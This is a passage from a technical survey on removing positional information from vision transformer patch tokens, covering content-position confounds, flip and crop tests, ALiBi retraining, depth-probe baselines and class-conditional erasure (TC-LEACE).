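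The same comparison would work for cleaned tokens, using the value for the true labels as the target. But a match would not prove that the method had removed the right information, because a method could lose some of the real layout and keep an equal amount of artificial position. The measure also misses position information that is too weak to move a patch into another cluster.

### Testing the positional factor for content

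The link between content and position also affects the average token at each position. If a token is the sum of a content part and a part g(p) that depends only on its position p, the positional factor is

a(p) = [average content at p − overall average content] + [g(p) − average of g].

The first bracket is typical content, and averaging over more photographs doesn't shrink it. To measure it, the experimenter can move the content in the photographs, recalculate the factors and compare them with the originals.

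One way is to turn the photographs upside down. Suppose a feature is 1 for sky and 0 for everything else, and the positional encoding adds 0.2 in the top half and subtracts 0.2 in the bottom half. With sky at the same rates as before, the averages are:

| Photographs | Average at top | Average at bottom | Factor at top | Factor at bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 0.8 | −0.1 | +0.45 | −0.45 |
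| Upside down | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.05 | +0.05 |

The two factors at the top average 0.20, which is the true effect of position. Half the difference between them is 0.25, which is the contribution of sky. A left–right flip wouldn't reveal this contribution, because sky is equally common on both sides. Neither flip reveals a bias towards objects in the centre, because they stay there. A model may also process an upside-down scene differently from an upright one.

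Random crops can also separate content from position in the centre, but they need to be small. If each crop is half as tall as the photograph and starts at a random height, its top row always comes from the upper half of the photograph and its bottom row from the lower half. In the example, sky would still fill 60% of the top row and 10% of the bottom row. With crops a tenth as tall as the photograph, the two rows come from nearly the same range of heights, and sky fills about 38% and 32%. Small crops need high-resolution originals, and they show textures and fragments instead of whole objects.

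Shuffling the patches, as Mannes and colleagues did, gives every position the same content but destroys each patch's surroundings. Noise images like those in SOAP contain no objects. However, the positional signal may differ in strength on such images, so a difference from the original factors might not be caused by content.

Each manipulation has its own side effects, so agreement between several of them is more convincing than any single result. To get a baseline for sampling error, one can also split the original photographs into two random halves and calculate the factors from each. If the factors from upright and upside-down images differ much more than those from the two halves, the original factors probably include some content.

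### Moving content across the grid

The 2024 method of Yang and colleagues, introduced in the section on subtraction, uses crops for the separation itself. A photograph's content moves across the grid from crop to crop while the positional pattern stays fixed, so the method can estimate a content term f, a positional term g, and their interaction h.

A simplified case shows why this works. Leave out h, and suppose that the crops differ only in their starting point t. Grid position p then shows place t + p in the photograph, and its token is f(t + p) + g(p). If another pair of functions, f′ and g′, fitted all the crops equally well, then

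f(t + p) − f′(t + p) = g′(p) − g(p)

for every t. The right side doesn't depend on t, so the left side has to be constant. The crops therefore determine both terms, apart from a constant vector that can move from one to the other. With uncropped photographs, t never changes, so any pattern can move between f and g.

Yang and colleagues also give reasons to attribute g to the positional encoding. A DINOv2 model trained without positional encoding did not show the grid-like pattern. In a video, the pattern stayed in nearly the same place while the scene changed.

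The interaction term is harder to interpret. The network that predicts h receives the finished token as input, so h could also encode content. Only a penalty on the size of h limits this.

Fitting the model to every photograph separately is slow, so Yang and colleagues train one additional transformer block, the denoiser, to predict f directly from the ordinary tokens. For a new image, the crops affect the separation only through what the denoiser learned in training. If it learned that certain features usually appear at the top of a photograph, it may keep or even strengthen those features. Testing it on images without a typical layout can show whether this happens.

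### Images with no preferred direction

Pawlowsky and colleagues ran such a test on 100 electron micrographs, drawn at random from a collection of 22,000. For each image, they fitted a linear regression on about 2.5% of the patches to predict the coordinates from the tokens, then tested it on the rest. They repeated this six times per image with different patches. Because neighbouring patches resemble each other, they also held out whole regions of the image, which made no significant difference. For comparison, they used 100 photographs of textures and 100 images of white noise.

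The final tokens of most self-supervised models contained a lot of position information. On micrographs, R² was 0.97 for DINOv3, 0.86 for the small DINOv2 and 0.79 for MAE. A supervised ViT, DeiT, CLIP and EVA02 scored 0.07 to 0.21. SAM, which was trained first with masked patches and then with labelled segmentation, scored 0.77, so supervision alone doesn't explain the difference.

They then retrained the small DINOv2 and a small DINOv3 model with an encoding called ALiBi, which lowers the attention score between two patches in proportion to their distance:

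score(i, j) = q_i · k_j − d(i, j).

Here d is the distance on the grid divided by the largest possible distance. The farthest patch therefore gets 37% (e⁻¹) of the attention weight of a patch at distance zero that matches equally well. Distances wrap around the edges, so the left column neighbours the right column, and every patch has the same set of distances to the others. This removes the border, which rotary models can use to recover absolute coordinates. But a real image doesn't continue from its right edge to its left, so a network could still detect the break in content there.

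Pawlowsky and colleagues switched off DINOv2's learned position vectors and trained the new model to reproduce the original's tokens. They set the four most positional channels to zero, but the other channels still contained position. As a control, they repeated the training with a fixed absolute encoding, and the positional bias returned. The improvement therefore depends on the new encoding, not just on retraining.

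The R² values before and after were:

| Model | Micrographs | Textures | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2, four channels set to zero | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| DINOv2 with the denoiser of Yang and colleagues | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| DINOv2, retrained with ALiBi | −0.06 | 0.26 | −0.91 |
| DINOv3 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| DINOv3, retrained with ALiBi | −0.31 | 0.17 | −0.94 |

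The denoiser removed little of the position information. It reduced the left–right bias but made the up–down bias more prominent. This may be because it had learned the vertical layout of photographs, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

A negative R² means the regression predicted position worse than always guessing the average would. A regression with 384 inputs and few training patches can easily get a negative R² by fitting chance patterns, so −0.94 is not stronger evidence than −0.06 that the tokens lack positional information. Fitting chance patterns could also hide a weak positional signal.

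The original models scored lower on textures than on micrographs, but the retrained models scored higher on textures. Photographs of surfaces often contain real gradients of light or perspective, and a model that represents content well should encode them. On white noise, which has no such gradients, the retrained models scored far below zero. Some of the remaining position information in textures is therefore probably content.

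Retraining had little effect on ordinary segmentation. With a linear head on ADE20K, the original DINOv2, the ALiBi version and a version retrained with no positional encoding all scored between 23.5 and 24.0 mIoU. The benchmark evidently requires little positional information, so it can't measure how much useful information about position the ALiBi version has lost.

The benefit appeared when micrographs of battery electrodes were segmented from a few user-drawn labels. Using DINOv2 tokens, with or without the denoiser, the classifier failed to predict some classes in the centre or at the bottom of the images. With the retrained models, the segmentation was much more even. The paper acknowledges that its sparse, widely spaced labels were a particularly hard case, and that more labels placed closer together can help the other models.

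The retrained DINOv2 handles large objects less well. When Pawlowsky and colleagues enlarged an image from 518 to 1,246 pixels, the model's tokens followed local colour and texture more than whole objects. The model also needed 765 MB of memory instead of 240 MB for an image of 1,500 by 1,500 pixels. For images of layered materials, where position is informative, users may want to add coordinates to the tokens afterwards, so that they can decide for each task whether a classifier should use position.

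### Why neighbouring patches still look alike

Neighbouring patches often remain similar after a method has removed position. Some position may be left, or the patches may simply show related content. *Into the Rabbit Hull* encountered this question in the final layers of DINOv2, where position occupies only about two dimensions. These are enough for a coarse pair of coordinates, and Pawlowsky and colleagues found that regression on the coordinates works about equally well at every depth.

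*Into the Rabbit Hull* projects the tokens of a photograph onto the space perpendicular to a position classifier's weight vectors, then colours each patch by the first three principal components of what remains. The colours still change smoothly across the image and follow the outlines of objects. The paper concludes that this smoothness comes from visual content rather than positional encoding.

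The check is visual, and the paper reports no new position probe on the projected tokens. The example in the section on projection showed that deleting a probe's weight directions can leave differences between the position averages. Information about position could also remain in the spread of features or in their combinations. The picture therefore can't establish the paper's claim that the projection removed position completely.

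Shared content still explains most of the smoothness better than position does. Position changes by the same amount from one patch to the next, whether or not an object's edge lies between them, so it can't explain why the colours change at outlines. Even before the removal, position accounted for little of the leading variation. On average, the positional directions matched roughly the third to fifth principal components within an image, not the first two. Untrained models with no positional encoding also produce similar tokens for neighbouring patches, as Mannes found on ordinary photographs. In the ALiBi version of DINOv2, the tokens still vary smoothly within an image, although position can't be recovered from them with a linear probe on micrographs.

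A more direct test would compare patches from different images. Adjacent grid positions in unrelated micrographs have no content in common, so if their cleaned tokens are more alike than tokens from distant positions, some position information remains. This test is informative after a projection. After subtraction, however, the average dot product between such tokens is close to zero by construction, just as a linear probe is bound to fail, so the test needs new images or a measure that also responds to spread.

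### Position as a baseline for depth

Like a position probe, a probe for a visual property can confound content with layout, because it can succeed partly by using position. In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) trained linear probes on a supervised ViT-B/16 to predict the average distance from the camera to what each patch shows, using indoor images from NYU Depth V2. The mean error was lowest in the middle layers, at 0.875 metres.

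In a copy of the network with random weights, the lowest error was about 1.07 metres. Sanghavi reports that this is clearly better than a constant guess and attributes it to position. In indoor photographs, the floor at the bottom is usually nearer than the wall at the top, and even an untrained network receives positional encodings. The trained network's error was about 18% lower than this baseline (the paper gives 23%), and only this difference is evidence that the network has learned depth information.

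The explanation for the baseline is plausible, but Sanghavi did not test it. An untrained network also preserves some of a patch's appearance. In the same study, probes on the untrained network detected object boundaries with an average precision of about 0.60, compared with about 0.34 for random guessing. Appearance may also help the untrained network predict depth, then, and switching off its positional encoding would show how much of the baseline comes from position.

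A simpler baseline would predict depth from the row and column alone, without any network. The row and column also help in judging a removal method. If a depth probe gets worse after the removal, it may have lost visual information or only the clue that low patches are near. Comparing a probe trained on the original tokens with one trained on the cleaned tokens plus the row and column can distinguish these. If the two perform equally well, the method has probably removed only position. If the second probe is worse, the method has also damaged visual information about depth, or at least put it in a form that the probe can't use.

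### Removing position within each content class

The sky-label argument rules out tokens that are both independent of position and accurate about sky, but tokens could still reveal no more about position than the content itself does. For this weaker target, sky patches should have the same average token at the top and the bottom, and so should non-sky patches. The overall averages may still differ because sky is more common at the top.

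In the upside-down example, the upright photographs averaged 0.8 at the top and −0.1 at the bottom, a difference of 0.9. Of this, 0.4 comes from the positional encoding, which adds 0.2 to every top patch and subtracts 0.2 from every bottom patch. The other 0.5 arises because sky is 50 percentage points more common at the top. Subtraction removes all 0.9, but the weaker target requires removing only the 0.4.

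He and colleagues developed a method for this called TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE). Unlike ordinary LEACE, it calculates the covariance between tokens and the unwanted label separately within each content class, then deletes all the resulting directions. The user needs both labels to calculate the map but can then apply it to new tokens without labels. They tested it on whole-image vectors with two classes and a two-valued attribute, not on patch position.

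In the chest X-rays, the diagnosis plays the role of content and the tube that of position. The results for RAD-DINO, as AUROC on new images, were:

| Prediction | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

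TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the linear probe's loss without making the tube easier to detect among images with the same diagnosis. The tube was still detectable because both methods protect only against linear predictors, and the last two rows include neural networks.

The third row shows why the usual check is misleading for this target. Across all images, the tube is easier to predict after TC-LEACE than after LEACE, which would make TC-LEACE look worse on an ordinary probe. This happens because TC-LEACE deliberately keeps the link between tube and diagnosis. A position probe should likewise score above chance on photographs after this kind of removal, so the informative result is its accuracy within each content class.

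He and colleagues also calculate how well the content label alone predicts the unwanted one. With two values each, the highest possible AUROC is

½ + ½ × (difference between the two groups' rates).

The content label alone gives an AUROC of at most 0.886 for the chest tube and 0.75 for the two halves of the sky example, where the rates are 60% and 10%. If a probe scores above this limit, the tokens contain more information than the content label does, but a lower score doesn't rule this out. After LEACE, the tube's AUROC was 0.804, below the limit, but the tube was still detectable among images with the same diagnosis.

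The advantage of TC-LEACE depends on how strongly the two labels are associated. He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of facial attributes, most of them only weakly associated. TC-LEACE reduced the linear probes' loss of accuracy where the association was strong, but made almost no difference elsewhere. Across all pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For patches, the method is therefore most likely to help with classes such as sky and floor, whose position is highly predictable.

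TC-LEACE also needs a content label for every patch used to calculate the map, and every class has to occur at every position. In the X-ray data, only about 100 of the images used for the calculation showed a tube without a collapsed lung. Among images without a collapsed lung, a logistic predictor detected the tube slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE, probably because the estimate was so noisy. Sky in the bottom row of a photograph would be similarly rare. With 50 such patches at one position, the typical error of their average over 768 whitened dimensions is √(768/50), or 3.9 standard deviations, compared with 0.39 for 5,000 patches.

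The number of deleted directions grows with the number of classes. With the 27 classes that Yu and colleagues use from COCO-Stuff, removing row and column information within each class would delete up to 54 of the 768 dimensions. Removing exact position would require deleting up to 27 × 195 = 5,265 directions, far more than 768. Subtracting a separate positional average for each class avoids this limit, but it requires a content label for every new patch too.

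Clusters of the model's own tokens could replace human labels, but the clusters may themselves depend on position. Yu and colleagues found that one cluster of MAE's keys contained the bottom-left corner of every image. In such a case, a method that removes position only within clusters leaves that corner identifiable.

The choice of classes also determines what counts as content. Sky is often paler near the horizon than higher up. If "sky" is a single class, TC-LEACE treats this difference as position and removes its linear trace. Separate classes for pale and deep blue sky would preserve the difference, but they would require more labels and leave fewer patches to estimate each average from.
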